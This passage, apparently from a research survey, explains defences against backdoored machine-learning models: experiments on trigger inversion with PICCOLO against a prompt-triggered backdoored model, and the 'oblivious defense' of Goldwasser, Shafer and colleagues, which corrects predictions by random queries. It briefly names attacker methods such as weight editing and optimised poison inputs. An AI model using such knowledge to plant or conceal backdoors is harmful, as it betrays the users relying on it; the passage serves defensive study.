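The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which trigger inversion is meant to obtain. This matters for the narrow triggers that GRASP and BELT produce, because a gradient search often misses them, even though a defender who had seen enough triggered images might learn to recognise them.

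Kaneko also tested how well inversion can supply these examples. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used an existing inversion method, PICCOLO, to propose likely triggers and labelled them by watching the backdoored model's responses. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

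The result therefore doesn't guarantee that a defender can find a poisoned backdoor from the weights alone. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the training randomness or optimise the poisoned inputs. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't tell whether the supplier used one of these methods.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove even an undetectable backdoor, comparing this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

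Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and calculates

P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) ).

For x = 17, y = 25 and u = 60, the program computes 77 and 65 (which is −35 modulo 100), then adds them modulo 100 to get 42. A corrupted answer to 17 + 25 would almost never matter, because the user doesn't ask that question directly. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

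A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. To get a prediction for an input x*, the defender chooses two random inputs on a straight line through x*, queries the model at both, and extrapolates from the two answers back to x*. If the model predicts 4 at distance 1 from x* and 7 at distance 2 in the same direction, the prediction at x* is 1, even if a backdoor would have made the model answer 50 there. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the predictions.

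Suppose the inputs have n dimensions and the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most of them. Under the theorem's conditions, the corrected prediction for every x*, including one chosen by the attacker, is then within δ of a clean model's prediction, except with negligible probability. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled data to make the correction. However, the possible error can grow by a factor of 20n.

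The random inputs must come from the whole range of ordinary inputs. Some other defences add noise to x*, but this queries the model only on inputs near x*, and an attacker can corrupt its outputs on all of those without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomial relationships. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model instead of correcting one prediction at a time. All these methods only need to query the suspect model. They assume nothing about how the attacker built it, but they require it to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a small labelled sample.

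This approach also avoids the problem of the honest camera. In the 2024 paper, a backdoor is an attacker's choice among the many models that are accurate on average. The defender replaces the delivered model's predictions with ones that would be nearly the same whichever accurate model the supplier had delivered, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the supplier was honest.

The guarantee depends on knowing something about the true relationship between inputs and answers. Photographs and their labels don't follow a linear rule or a simple polynomial. The paper presents its results only as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day protect real models.
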